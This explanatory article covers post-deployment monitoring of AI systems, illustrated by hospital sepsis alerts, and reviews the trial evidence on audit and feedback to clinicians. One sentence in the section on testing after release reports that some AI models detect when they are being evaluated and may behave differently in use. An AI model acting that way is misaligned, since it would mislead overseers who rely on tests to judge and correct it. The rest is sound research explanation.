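# Monitoring AI systems after deployment, and whether feedback changes behaviour

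## What is monitoring after deployment, and who gets the feedback?

Monitoring after deployment means measuring an AI system while people use it for real work, rather than testing it before release. Organisations do it to learn whether the system still works as they intended, and to notice harm early enough to act. Other fields adopted similar practices earlier. Hospitals audit how their staff treat patients, factories chart the output of their machines, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects. Medical researchers have also run randomised trials to test whether people who receive such measurements change what they do.

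### An alert for sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a faulty response of the body to an infection. In December 2022, two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using an AI alert for it (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). Every hour the model, COMPOSER, uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines to calculate a risk score for sepsis in the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a physician at once.

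Before the nurses received any alerts, the hospital ran the model in silent mode, in which it scored real patients and a team of physicians reviewed the scores for accuracy and usefulness. The alerts went live on 7 December 2022. That step is deployment, which means putting a system to use in real work. The hospital is the deployer, and since the same research group built the model, it is also close to being the developer, though the two are often separate organisations.

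The team used a dashboard to compare the median value of every input with limits taken from the training data, because a median outside its limits would suggest that the patients or the records had changed. In biweekly checks, the team also calculated the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it catches) and its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). These checks need ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each patient, which is only available later. The study counted patients as septic only if they had signs of organ failure, a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so nobody could mark an alert right or wrong on the day it fired. The team had also written down in advance how far performance could fall before they would retrain the model, and it had not yet fallen that far when they published.

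Besides measuring the model, the researchers recorded how often staff completed the "sepsis bundle", a set of steps that includes a blood culture before antibiotics and antibiotics within three hours, and how many patients died in hospital. Bundle completion is a process measure, which tracks what was done, and deaths are an outcome measure, which tracks what resulted. The distinction comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains it along with a third type, structural measures, such as the ratio of staff to patients. For a process measure, CMS's *Types of Measures Overview*, from the agency that runs Medicare, asks for a scientific basis for believing that the step, done well, makes the desired outcome more likely.

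Outcome measures such as death rates track what everyone cares about, but they are harder to interpret. AHRQ notes that an outcome has many causes, many of them outside the provider's control, and that the statistical methods used to adjust for sicker patients are imperfect. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns in its guidance for hospitals, *Hospital Sepsis Program Core Elements*, that a sepsis campaign makes staff diagnose milder cases, which lowers the apparent death rate. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die. If staff now also label 25 mild cases as sepsis and all of those patients survive, the death rate drops from 20% to 16%, even though the same number of people died.

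The San Diego team gave nurses frequent feedback and teaching during and after the alert's introduction. In medicine, "audit and feedback" has a fairly exact meaning. Cochrane, an international body that pools medical trials, defines it in its review *Audit and feedback* as measuring clinical performance over a specified period and comparing it with a professional standard or target (the audit), then giving the resulting data to clinicians or their teams (the feedback). The people who get the data are called the recipients.

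The sepsis alert is not feedback under this definition, because it informs an immediate decision about a patient. Feedback would be a monthly figure for how often nurses on one unit passed alerts on to a physician, shown alongside other units' figures. CDC suggests a similar measure, the share of alerts that clinicians snooze, ignore or act on.

### Why test again after release?

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the broadest official definition. It defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application", and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. It covers only the system and the parts that interact with it directly, and leaves out wider matters such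 as economic trends. San Diego's silent trial is a borderline case, because the model was working on live patients but had no effect on their care. An audit clearly fits the definition, although *New Report*, NIST's summary of the findings, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why tests before release are not enough. Developers test mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so one good result does not guarantee the next. A deployed system also includes servers, tools and filters around the model, and attackers can target any of them. Researchers have also found models that detect when someone is evaluating them, and these models may behave differently in use.

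These reasons matter more for some systems than for others. The NIST report is mainly about generative AI, which writes text or acts through software. COMPOSER is a simpler network that turns a set of numbers into a score, and nobody suspects that it can recognise a test. Its developers were worried about drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answers. Patients and treatments change, so a model that was accurate on last year's patients can be wrong about this year's.

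The NIST report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It collects the views of practitioners and researchers, but does not measure how often monitoring catches a failure that earlier tests missed.

### Detect, tell, act, improve

For monitoring to improve results, someone has to detect a problem, someone has to tell a person who can do something about it, that person has to act, and the action has to fix the problem. Any of the first three steps can succeed while the next one fails.

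A second sepsis alert, at the University of Michigan's hospital, used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the university admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses were reporting too many alerts, and the university paused them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the chair of the hospital's AI committee, describes the alerts as spurious. According to the letter, the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was relying on a pattern that no longer held.

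The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts that the same model generated in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model generated 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients three weeks after it. But Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, and they are more careful than the letter about the cause of the increase. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so an accurate model might also have generated more alerts per patient.

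At Michigan, people detected a problem, reported it and acted within weeks, which is fast. It is unknown whether patients did better as a result. The pause ended the interruptions, but it may also have delayed the recognition of some real sepsis, and we can't tell which effect was greater by counting alerts.

Many hospitals seem to hold measurements that their staff do not regularly see in a usable form. CDC's *Hospital Sepsis Management and Practices* gives the results of a survey that 5,430 US hospitals completed about their work in 2025. Of these, 79% said they monitor how they treat sepsis and 74% said they monitor outcomes such as deaths, but only 31% said they report treatment and outcome data to clinical and hospital leaders at routine intervals. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because hospitals could answer yes to the reporting question only if their reports included figures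 for each unit, trends over time and comparisons with others. The answers are also self-reported. Still, the wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 40 percentage points.

With AI, the weakest step may be the one from reporting a problem to acting on it. Rao and colleagues quote an anonymous participant in the NIST workshops who said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". San Diego's preset trigger for retraining is one such plan.

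Acting on alerts can also fail to help. Staff who respond to every alert will treat more sepsis early, but they will also give antibiotics to people who do not need them. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the effect of their alert on patients who turned out not to have sepsis. A process measure such as prompt antibiotics for septic patients would look excellent whether or not other patients were treated unnecessarily.

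### What feedback can change

When someone says that a hospital "used feedback to improve its AI", they could mean any of three things.

A claim that feedback changed behaviour could mean that people changed. Nurses might learn to take an alert more seriously, or a physician might learn to overrule one. Medical audit and feedback aims at this kind of change, and CDC says that reporting can "motivate behavior change". The people who change could also be the AI's overseers, or those whose habits the AI has altered. Finlayson and colleagues cite a system for reading mammograms that radiologists came to rely on so much that they became worse at spotting disease themselves. The remedy there is to train the radiologists, and the software could stay as it is.

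Changed behaviour could mean that the organisation changed. It might give a committee the power to switch a system off, or make it easy for staff to report a concern. Finlayson and colleagues want communication to go both ways, so that a clinician who raises a problem hears that the committee has noted it and what the committee did. Changes like these remain when staff leave, whereas a nurse who has learned to distrust a bad alert takes that knowledge with her.

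Or they could mean that the model changed. Here the analogy with medicine fails, because a doctor who reads a poor report may do better next month without anyone else's help, while an AI model stays the same unless somebody alters it or its surroundings. Engineers can recalibrate it, so that about 20% of the patients it scores at 20% risk do fall ill. They can also retrain it on newer data or redesign it. Some algorithms adapt to new data automatically, but only because someone built them to and left that function on. Similarly, clicking the thumbs-down button in a chatbot changes the underlying model only if the developer trains on the clicks.

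The systems around a model matter because its outputs depend on its inputs. A routine update to a hospital's record software can redefine a variable and so change the model's scores, even though the model is the same. Correcting the variable fixes the problem without changing the model. In Michigan, the committee likewise changed what reached the nurses but didn't change Epic's model.

The right recipient therefore depends on the fault. A developer can retrain a model, which nurses cannot do, but it cannot fix a ward where nobody answers the alerts. When the developer and deployer are separate, the developer may not learn of the fault. Rao and colleagues note that a developer often does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds.

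### How trials measure the effect of feedback

Suppose a hospital starts sending its nurses monthly reports in January and has fewer deaths by June. By then winter has ended, some staff have changed, and the patients are different people, so the reports may not have caused the drop. The San Diego study also compared patients before and after a change, in this case the alert going live. Boussina and colleagues adjusted for season, crowding and severity of illness, but still say their findings do not allow firm conclusions about cause.

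A randomised trial assigns feedback by chance, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck. Researchers can then calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. Feedback is awkward to randomise patient by patient, because a nurse who has read a report cannot forget it when treating the next person. Researchers therefore often randomise whole wards, practices or hospitals, in what is called a cluster-randomised trial.

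Patients in one hospital share staff and habits, so their results resemble each other, and each extra patient adds less information than a patient from a different hospital. If each hospital is a cluster of *m* patients, and the correlation between patients in the same cluster is *ρ*, a total of *n* patients is worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, with 20 hospitals, 100 patients in each and a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 patients provide roughly as much information as 336 independent patients. Ignoring this correlation when analysing a trial makes the results look far more certain than they are.

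For results of the yes-or-no kind, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug, Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, distinguish difference measures from ratio measures. The absolute difference, or risk difference, is one share minus the other. If 60% of patients get the drug in the feedback group and 50% in the comparison group, the difference is 10 percentage points. (It is also a relative increase of 20%, which sounds like more.)

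The odds ratio takes longer to explain. Odds are the number of times something happens for each time it does not, so a share of 50% means odds of 1 and a share of 60% means odds of 1.5. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. It is easy to misread 1.5 as "50% more patients", which is wrong here, and the same odds ratio can stand for quite different absolute gains. In each row of this invented example it is 1.5:

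| Comparison group | Feedback group | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |

Any such figure is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how precise it is. Strictly, if researchers repeated a study endlessly and its assumptions held, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. The textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics* warns against the common misreading that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. In practice, both ends of the interval matter. An estimated gain of 10 points with an interval from 2 to 18 is probably a real gain, but it could be trivial or large. If the interval runs from −3 to 23, the data are also compatible with a small loss.

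Reviews of many trials often also give a median and an interquartile range. When the results are put in order, the median is the middle one, and the interquartile range runs from the value a quarter of the way up to the value three quarters of the way up. If seven trials had gains of −2, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 35 points, the median would be 4 and the interquartile range 1 to 10, but the mean would be 8 because of the 35-point gain. The interquartile range describes how much the trials differ from each other, while a confidence interval around their average describes how well that average is known. With enough trials, the confidence interval can be narrow even when the results vary widely.

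## How is audit and feedback meant to change what people do?

Feedback to clinicians works well in some places and badly in others, and researchers have proposed theories to explain why. The most detailed one for medicine, *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)* (Brown, Gude and colleagues, 2019), describes feedback as a cycle of steps. Each step takes some work from the people involved, and if a step fails, the cycle stops there. According to an older theory from psychology, which covers feedback of every kind, including school grades and staff appraisals, feedback can make performance worse.

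### One prescriber, step by step

A family doctor in Ontario, Canada, might prescribe antibiotics more often than most of her colleagues, sometimes for viral infections, which antibiotics cannot cure. In *Process evaluation of two large randomized controlled trials*, Shuldiner, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) interviewed 45 Ontario doctors who had received feedback on their antibiotic prescribing, and used CP-FIT to interpret their answers. In the trials, feedback reduced prescribing by about 5% over six months compared with no feedback (95% confidence interval 4% to 6%).

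The cycle begins with *goal setting*, when someone chooses the standard. Public Health Ontario, the agency that sent the letters in one of the trials, set its target at the level of the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors. According to Brown and colleagues, recipients are more likely to accept a goal they find clinically meaningful, relevant to their job and within their control. Doctors may find the Ontario target arbitrary, and one interviewee asked how the agency knew that the lowest quarter were not prescribing too little.

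*Data collection and analysis* often fails when recipients have to gather the figures themselves, because they lack the time or the skills. Ontario avoided this by using existing records. But the records of dispensed medicines were complete only for patients aged 65 and over, which caused trouble later in the cycle.

The next step, *feedback* in the narrow sense, is sending the result. The doctor's letter gives her rate of antibiotic prescriptions per visit, a graph comparing it with other doctors' rates, and the share of her prescriptions that last more than seven days. Then she has to open it, which Brown and colleagues call *interaction*. They found that more people receive a report that arrives by email than one they have to look for, and that feedback given only in meetings often misses clinicians who can't attend. The Ontario researchers interviewed only doctors who confirmed that they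 had read their letters, so the interviews can't show how many letters went unread.

*Perception* means understanding the result. A comparison with colleagues or with her own past figures can help the doctor see whether her rate is high. A long report that gives every measure equal weight makes this harder. Some Ontario doctors paid more attention to the average than to the target and were content to be near the average.

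If the result surprises her, she may want to check it, an optional step called *verification*. This is easier when the report lists the patients behind the figure, and the list also shows her whose care she could still correct. The Ontario reports gave only rates, so she would have to search her own records. Checking can also end the cycle if it turns up errors. Brown and colleagues quote a Californian physician who looked up the diabetic patients marked as having missing or poor test results and found six errors in the first two pages.

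*Acceptance* requires her to believe that the figure represents her work. If she works in a walk-in clinic, where she sees people on the day they fall ill, she may object to being compared with doctors whose patients wait longer for an appointment. The researchers had foreseen this, so some letters adjusted the comparison for differences in patients and practices. Many doctors who received the adjusted version still said it did not fit their practice, and in the trial it reduced prescribing no more than the unadjusted version did. Other doctors doubted that data on patients over 65 could represent all their patients, or pointed out that patients sometimes collect a "wait-and-see" prescription and never take it.

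Even if she accepts the figure, she may not form an *intention* to change. Many interviewees thought they were already doing their best to avoid unnecessary antibiotics, so they did not look for new ways to cut down.

An intention then has to become *behaviour* in a busy clinic. A doctor with a full waiting room and an insistent patient she has never met can write a prescription more quickly than she can explain why it won't help. In one trial, researchers mailed some doctors a pad of "viral prescriptions", sheets of advice to give patients instead of an antibiotic. The doctors liked the idea but seldom handed out the sheets, and prescribing was no lower among those who received the pad.

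Finally, the new behaviour has to produce *clinical performance improvement*. Brown and colleagues distinguish changes in the care of one patient at a time from changes to the organisation. The doctor could decide to refuse antibiotics more often, or her practice could add a reminder to its record software that appears whenever anyone starts to prescribe them. Brown and colleagues found that organisational changes often led to greater improvement, because each one affects many patients. They also found that clinicians sometimes manipulated the data to look better, or neglected other work to concentrate on what the audit measured. A lower prescribing rate is also only a process measure, and may partly reflect patients who went without an antibiotic they needed.

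The doctors responded more readily to the figure on how long their prescriptions lasted. The advice on shorter courses was new to many of them, and they could follow it without arguing with patients, since those who want an antibiotic rarely mind how many days they take it. One doctor started prescribing shorter courses as soon as the letter arrived. Another had already tried three-day courses for urinary infections, seen too many infections return, and settled on five days.

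The interviewees were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the 5% reduction was in how often doctors prescribed, not for how long. But both figures came in the same report from the same agency, so distrust of the agency cannot explain why doctors welcomed one and resisted the other. The advice on length was newer and easier to follow, and the interviews do not show which of these explains the difference.

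### Why the cycle stops

Brown and colleagues use seven mechanisms to explain why feedback gets through a step or fails there.

| Mechanism | Meaning | In the prescriber's case |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How simple each step is to carry out | One rate and one graph are quicker to read than a report on many topics |
| Relative advantage | Whether recipients think the feedback is better than other ways of working | She sees little use in a report if she thinks she already knows how she prescribes |
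| Resource match | Whether recipients have the time, staff, skills and equipment to respond | She needs time to explain why an antibiotic won't help |
| Compatibility | Whether the feedback fits recipients' values, needs and routines | A paper pad is little use in a telephone consultation |
| Credibility | Whether recipients trust the feedback | She doubts a figure that leaves out her younger patients |
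| Social influence | How far the feedback makes use of relations between colleagues | She does not want to prescribe more than her peers |
| Actionability | How easily recipients can act, and how directly the action affects patients | She can write a shorter course for her next patient |

They condense these into three general propositions. First, clinicians and organisations have a limited capacity to deal with feedback, so it works best when it takes little effort, seems worth the trouble or brings extra help (complexity, relative advantage and resource match). Second, they have strong beliefs about how to care for patients, and feedback works best when it fits those beliefs (compatibility, credibility and social influence). Third, feedback works best when it directly supports what clinicians do for individual patients (actionability).

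Brown and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with the second proposition. Feedback is supposed to fit what clinicians believe, but its purpose is to change what they do. A letter that showed no problem would best fit the doctor's view of herself as a careful prescriber. Brown and colleagues suggest that a poor result can motivate clinicians because it conflicts with their belief that they provide good care. In Ontario, though, doctors with low prescribing rates were generally more accepting of the feedback, while high prescribers gave many reasons why the figures did not apply to them.

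### What the theory rests on

CP-FIT comes from a synthesis of 65 papers that used interviews, focus groups or observation to study 73 feedback programmes. Brown and colleagues collected 1,369 excerpts from these papers, drafted explanations with the help of 30 existing theories, and revised the explanations as they read more papers. They had high confidence in 42 of the resulting hypotheses and less confidence in more than 200 others. One of the high-confidence hypotheses is that feedback works better when it uses recent data.

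Evidence of this kind is good at suggesting causes. In an interview, a doctor can explain that she ignored her letter because it covered only older patients, which a prescribing rate cannot show. An interview can't measure how much prescribing would have fallen if the letter had covered everyone. People may also be wrong about why they acted, or give the reason that makes them look best. Brown and colleagues judged that all 65 papers had limitations, and that nine had major ones. They warn that even the factors in their high-confidence hypotheses may have negligible effects on care, since they are confident in the pattern but not in its size.

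The cycle is still useful for finding weak points in a programme. *Opportunities to improve the impact of two national clinical audit programmes* (Willis, Wood and colleagues, 2022) applied it to UK audits of diabetes and of serious injuries. The diabetes audit had moved from annual to quarterly data, and the injury audit had given hospitals a new tool for exploring their results. After interviewing 19 people, the researchers concluded that both audits set goals and delivered feedback adequately, but lacked the steps of intention, behaviour and improvement. If that is right, fresher data and better software may achieve little until someone also helps hospitals decide what to do. But several interviewees were researchers or patient representatives, and the pandemic stopped the team from observing the audits in use, as planned. The findings are informed opinions about the design of the audits,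 so they do not establish that clinicians failed to act.

### When feedback makes people worse

The older theory is Feedback Intervention Theory, which Kluger and DeNisi (1996) proposed in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. They first did a meta-analysis, pooling 607 comparisons from earlier studies between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not, with 23,663 observations in all. The studies scored performance in different ways, so Kluger and DeNisi expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a typical person with feedback does better than about 66% of people without it.

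In more than a third of the comparisons, however, the people who received feedback did worse. Kluger and DeNisi report that neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative can explain this. Two years later, in *Feedback Interventions*, they traced the belief that feedback nearly always helps partly to an influential 1956 review, whose author had passed over contrary results. He had also treated people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their work.

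The meta-analysis shows that feedback does harm often enough that nobody should assume a new form of it is safe. It does not imply that a third of hospital audits do harm, because its comparisons come from many kinds of task, and some of the feedback was praise or destructive criticism, which the Ontario doctors did not receive.

According to the theory, people compare feedback with a goal or standard, and a gap between the two prompts them to respond. They can work harder to close the gap, lower the standard, or reject the message. The Ontario doctors who were satisfied to be near the average had in effect chosen an easier standard than the agency's, and those who said the comparison did not apply to them had rejected the message.

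People can attend to only a few gaps at once, so their attention determines which ones matter. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* distinguishes attention to the details of a task, to the task as a whole, and to the self. It reports that feedback became less effective as it moved attention towards the self. A doctor who reads her letter and wonders whether she is a bad doctor is not thinking about how to handle the next patient with a cough. Worry uses up mental effort that the task needs, and the emotions it brings can also interfere. Praise can have a similar effect because it also directs attention to the person. In the meta-analysis, both praise and destructive criticism were associated with smaller gains.

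The damage should be greatest on difficult tasks. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more when a task was simple or familiar. They note that the people who most need feedback may benefit least from it. They recommend combining feedback with clear goals, which keep attention on the task, and testing whether the feedback works instead of assuming it does.

### Where the two theories disagree

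The theories disagree most clearly about comparison with peers. Brown and colleagues predict that it makes feedback more effective, because clinicians want to do as well as their colleagues. Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts the opposite, because comparison with other people draws attention away from the task. The Ontario trials compared adjusted with unadjusted peer figures, but they could not settle this disagreement because every version of the feedback included peer figures.

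A trial could settle this by randomising practices to letters that are identical except for the peer comparison. It would be more informative if it measured both how often doctors prescribe antibiotics and for how long. Shortening a course is simple, so attention to the self should do little harm there and might even help. Deciding whether a feverish patient needs an antibiotic at all is harder, and here Kluger and DeNisi's theory predicts that the comparison will backfire. Brown and colleagues' theory, CP-FIT, predicts that it will help with both. If doctors who saw their peers' figures prescribed unnecessary antibiotics more often than doctors who did not, that would favour Kluger and DeNisi. A smaller benefit for the harder decision would be consistent with both theories, since CP-FIT also allows for actions that are difficult to carry out.

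The theories also differ on what happens when feedback fails. In CP-FIT, a failed step mostly means that nothing changes, apart from side effects such as manipulated data, but Kluger and DeNisi expect some feedback to make people worse at the task itself. To detect that harm, a trial needs a group that receives no feedback, because comparing two kinds of letter can't show whether the less effective one is harmful or just weak. An average can also hide harm to some recipients, so researchers would have to decide in advance which doctors to examine separately, such as those with the highest rates.

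A third point of disagreement is whether targets make feedback more effective. Kluger and DeNisi found that setting goals strengthened the effect of feedback, but Brown and colleagues found only minimal evidence that targets mattered. Researchers could easily test this by adding a target to a random half of the letters in the trial that tests the peer comparison.

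## How much does feedback change professional practice, and does repeating it help?

Audit and feedback usually improves what clinicians do, but not by much. Across 177 randomised studies that compared it with a control group, Cochrane found that it increased how often clinicians followed the recommended practice by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted average of 6.2 points. Some programmes achieved far more, while about a quarter of the results showed either no gain or a loss. Researchers have had less success explaining these differences. The most puzzling finding is that studies that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than studies that did not.

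### The average effect

The whole review covers 292 studies. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them, and it most often concerned prescribing (47% of studies) or ordering tests (35%). Only 9% of the studies took place in low- or middle-income countries. The reviewers estimated the average effect from 558 yes-or-no results, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug, in the 177 studies.

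The average gain is more than twice the median, partly because gains were very large in a few studies. The interquartile range is 0.0 to 8.6 points.

The two figures also differ in how the evidence is weighted. The median seems to give all 558 results equal weight. For the average, the reviewers allowed for several results coming from one study, and gave more weight to studies with more independent information. Suppose one trial measures a single practice and finds a gain of 12 points, and another measures five practices and finds gains of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2. The median of the six results is 1.5 points, but the trials' own averages are 12 and 1, which average 6.5. Both figures are correct, but the median is a better guide to how much a typical practice changed, and the average to what many programmes would achieve in total.

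Cochrane also expresses the effect as an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.64). If clinicians follow a recommendation for 50% of patients, feedback would raise that to 59.5% (odds of 1 become 1.47, and 1.47 / 2.47 = 59.5%). If they already follow it for 90%, it would rise to 93.0% (odds of 9 become 13.23, and 13.23 / 14.23 = 93.0%). The second gain is only 3 points, but it is arguably more impressive because it reaches 30% of the patients who weren't being treated as recommended, compared with 19% in the first case. Both figures assume that the odds ratio is the same at either baseline, which an average across many studies doesn't establish.

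The confidence interval of 4.1 to 8.2 points is for the average gain. To estimate what the next hospital to try feedback should expect, reviewers can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, a review of attempts to reduce tests and treatments that do patients little good, reports both intervals for feedback. In six trials, feedback reduced the use of such care, with an odds ratio of 0.82, a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00 and a prediction interval from 0.48 to 1.40. If 30% of patients now get a scan they don't need, the average effect would reduce that to 26%, but a particular programme could plausibly end up anywhere between 17% and 37.5%. Although six trials are too few to fix this range precisely, and the reviewers have low certainty in the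 result, a manager should still plan for the possibility that feedback does nothing.

Most of the programmes in the Cochrane review did more than send feedback. Of the 678 groups in the 292 studies, 56% included education for clinicians and 15% included reminders. Studies with more of these additions had larger effects. If a hospital gives its doctors a report, a training day and a pop-up reminder, and the comparison hospital gets nothing, the trial measures the combined effect of all three. The average of 6.2 points is therefore best read as the effect of programmes built around feedback, and a report alone may well do less.

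Cochrane judged 46% of the studies to have a low risk of bias and 39% a high risk, with most of the rest unclear, and it has moderate certainty in the average. The evidence is older than its publication date suggests, because the 2025 and 2026 versions both rely on searches that ended in June 2020. The reviewers searched again in February 2022 but did not add the new studies to the analysis. *Efectos sobre la práctica profesional de las auditorías con retroalimentación* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026) reprints the abstract of the 2025 version in Spanish, and its figures match those in the 2026 version.

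These results measure what clinicians did and provide little evidence about whether patients were better off. Only six studies in the 2012 version of the review reported yes-or-no outcomes for patients. The median difference was 0.4 percentage points, with results on both sides of zero. This doesn't show that patients gain nothing, because a change of a few points in a process measure would rarely produce a detectable change in deaths or complications unless the trial were enormous.

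### Large gains, small gains and none

In the Ontario antibiotic trials, an agency sent feedback cheaply to thousands of doctors. In one trial, researchers assigned four doctors to receive a letter for every one who did not. Shuldiner and colleagues report that the average prescribing rate was 56.0 among doctors who received feedback and 59.4 among those who did not, which is the 5% reduction mentioned earlier. Rates varied far more than that between doctors, with a standard deviation of 42.0 in the comparison group, so the feedback lowered the average by about 0.08 standard deviations. Kluger and DeNisi's average effect, across all kinds of tasks and feedback, was 0.41 standard deviations.

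*Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that feedback cut unnecessary antibiotic courses by 23%, with a confidence interval from 13% to 32%. The 5% reduction in Ontario covers all antibiotic prescriptions, including those that patients needed, so the two results may be closer than they look. If a quarter of prescriptions were unnecessary, cutting those by 23% would reduce the total by about 6%. The pooled trials used different definitions of an unnecessary prescription, and their results varied much more than chance would explain.

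*Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes one of the largest gains on record, from a trial in 25 hospitals in rural China that aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing for children with nose and throat infections. At monthly staff meetings, colleagues reviewed each doctor's prescribing rate, and doctors in the highest 10% had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. Within six months, the share of these children who got antibiotics fell from 82% to 40%, compared with a fall from 75% to 70% in hospitals that carried on as usual. After adjusting for the groups' starting rates and other differences, the researchers estimated a reduction of 29 percentage points.

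This programme differed from the Ontario letters in almost every respect. Its doctors had much more room to improve, and they discussed their figures with colleagues instead of reading them alone. The worst performers had to justify themselves. The hospitals also trained doctors and taught parents about antibiotics, which may have reduced pressure on doctors to prescribe. Any of these could account for much of the difference, and the trial can't separate their effects, because the comparison hospitals had none of them.

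Feedback can work for one target and fail for another, even within one trial. Researchers in West Yorkshire, England, randomly assigned 144 general practices to different packages of support for following clinical guidelines. The packages included quarterly reports that ranked each practice against others, visits from trainers and software for finding the relevant patients. High-risk prescribing, meaning prescriptions with a high chance of causing harm such as bleeding in the gut, fell from 7.2% to 5.2%. Packages with the same reporting schedule had no effect on other targets, such as the control of diabetes. Ivers and Foy suggest this is because a doctor can stop a risky prescription herself, whereas controlling diabetes also depends on what the patient does.

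Feedback can also reduce how much something is used without making its use more appropriate. Badejo, Saleeb and colleagues (2024), in *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices*, pooled 11 randomised trials that aimed to reduce unnecessary scans and X-rays. Feedback led to 1.5 fewer tests per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.6), from a base of about 31, a reduction of roughly 5%. The share of tests that met clinical guidelines rose by about 3 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 7.7. Doctors may have cut useful and useless scans alike, or they may have cut mainly useless ones in trials too small to show it. Only six of the trials contributed to the estimate of appropriateness, and Badejo and colleagues have very low certainty in it.

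This review also provides some evidence on whether feedback has an effect apart from the other help it is often packaged with. In the six trials that compared feedback with usual practice or with a copy of the guidelines, feedback prevented an estimated 1.4 tests per 1,000 patients. In two other trials, both groups received some other help and one group also received feedback, which prevented an estimated 1.7 tests per 1,000. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the similarity is only suggestive, but it is consistent with feedback having an effect of its own.

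Feedback to whole hospitals had weaker results in two recent studies, neither randomised. *EASY-NET Program* (Angelici, Angioletti and colleagues, 2024) compared hospitals in the Lazio region of Italy that volunteered for meetings and tailored reports with hospitals that could only look up their results on a website. Over six months, the volunteers were asked to hold their own audit meetings after each report. Only one of four indicators for heart attacks and strokes improved relative to the comparison group. The share of stroke patients who returned to hospital within 30 days fell by 0.5 percentage points in the volunteer hospitals, which was 3.8 points better than the change in the comparison hospitals, so most of the difference came from the comparison hospitals getting worse. The feedback may have kept the volunteers from getting worse too, but with four indicators and no randomisation,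 luck or a difference between the hospitals is at least as likely an explanation.

The other study, *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, followed institutions before and after they received their audit results. It found no significant improvement on the indicators with the poorest results, where the researchers had expected the most progress. These indicators included written plans for follow-up and the involvement of relatives. Follow-up plans need cooperation between several services, which a single institution cannot arrange quickly.

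### Which kinds of feedback work better?

By 2003, researchers had a stable estimate of the average effect of feedback. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* added trials in order of publication and found that the estimate changed little after the first 30. Dozens of later trials still compared feedback with no feedback, although comparing one kind of feedback with another would have been more useful. But Ivers and Foy report that effects have grown slightly over the past decade, perhaps because people now design feedback better.

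To learn which features matter, reviewers have mostly relied on meta-regression. This technique treats each study as a single observation and tests whether studies with a given feature had larger effects. Cochrane found larger effects when feedback had these features:

- It measured the individual recipient and not the whole team.
- It compared recipients with top performers or a benchmark.
- It involved a local champion whom recipients already knew.
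- It was interactive, and not only a written report or a lecture.
- It came with facilitation, which means help in using the results.
- It included a plan of action.

The number of indicators made no clear difference, nor did comparing recipients with the average of all peers or letting them help write the action plan. Effects were larger when initial performance was poor, partly because high performers have less room to improve. A hospital that already gives a drug to 97% of patients can gain at most 3 percentage points. But poor performance sometimes persists because nobody on site can fix it, as in the rehabilitation study.

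The studies in a meta-regression are randomised, but the features that differ between them are not assigned at random. A team that arranges for a respected local doctor to deliver the feedback may also have more money, keener hospitals and an easier target. The reviewers adjusted for starting performance and for the number of additions to the feedback, such as training, but they could not adjust for everything, and they call these analyses exploratory.

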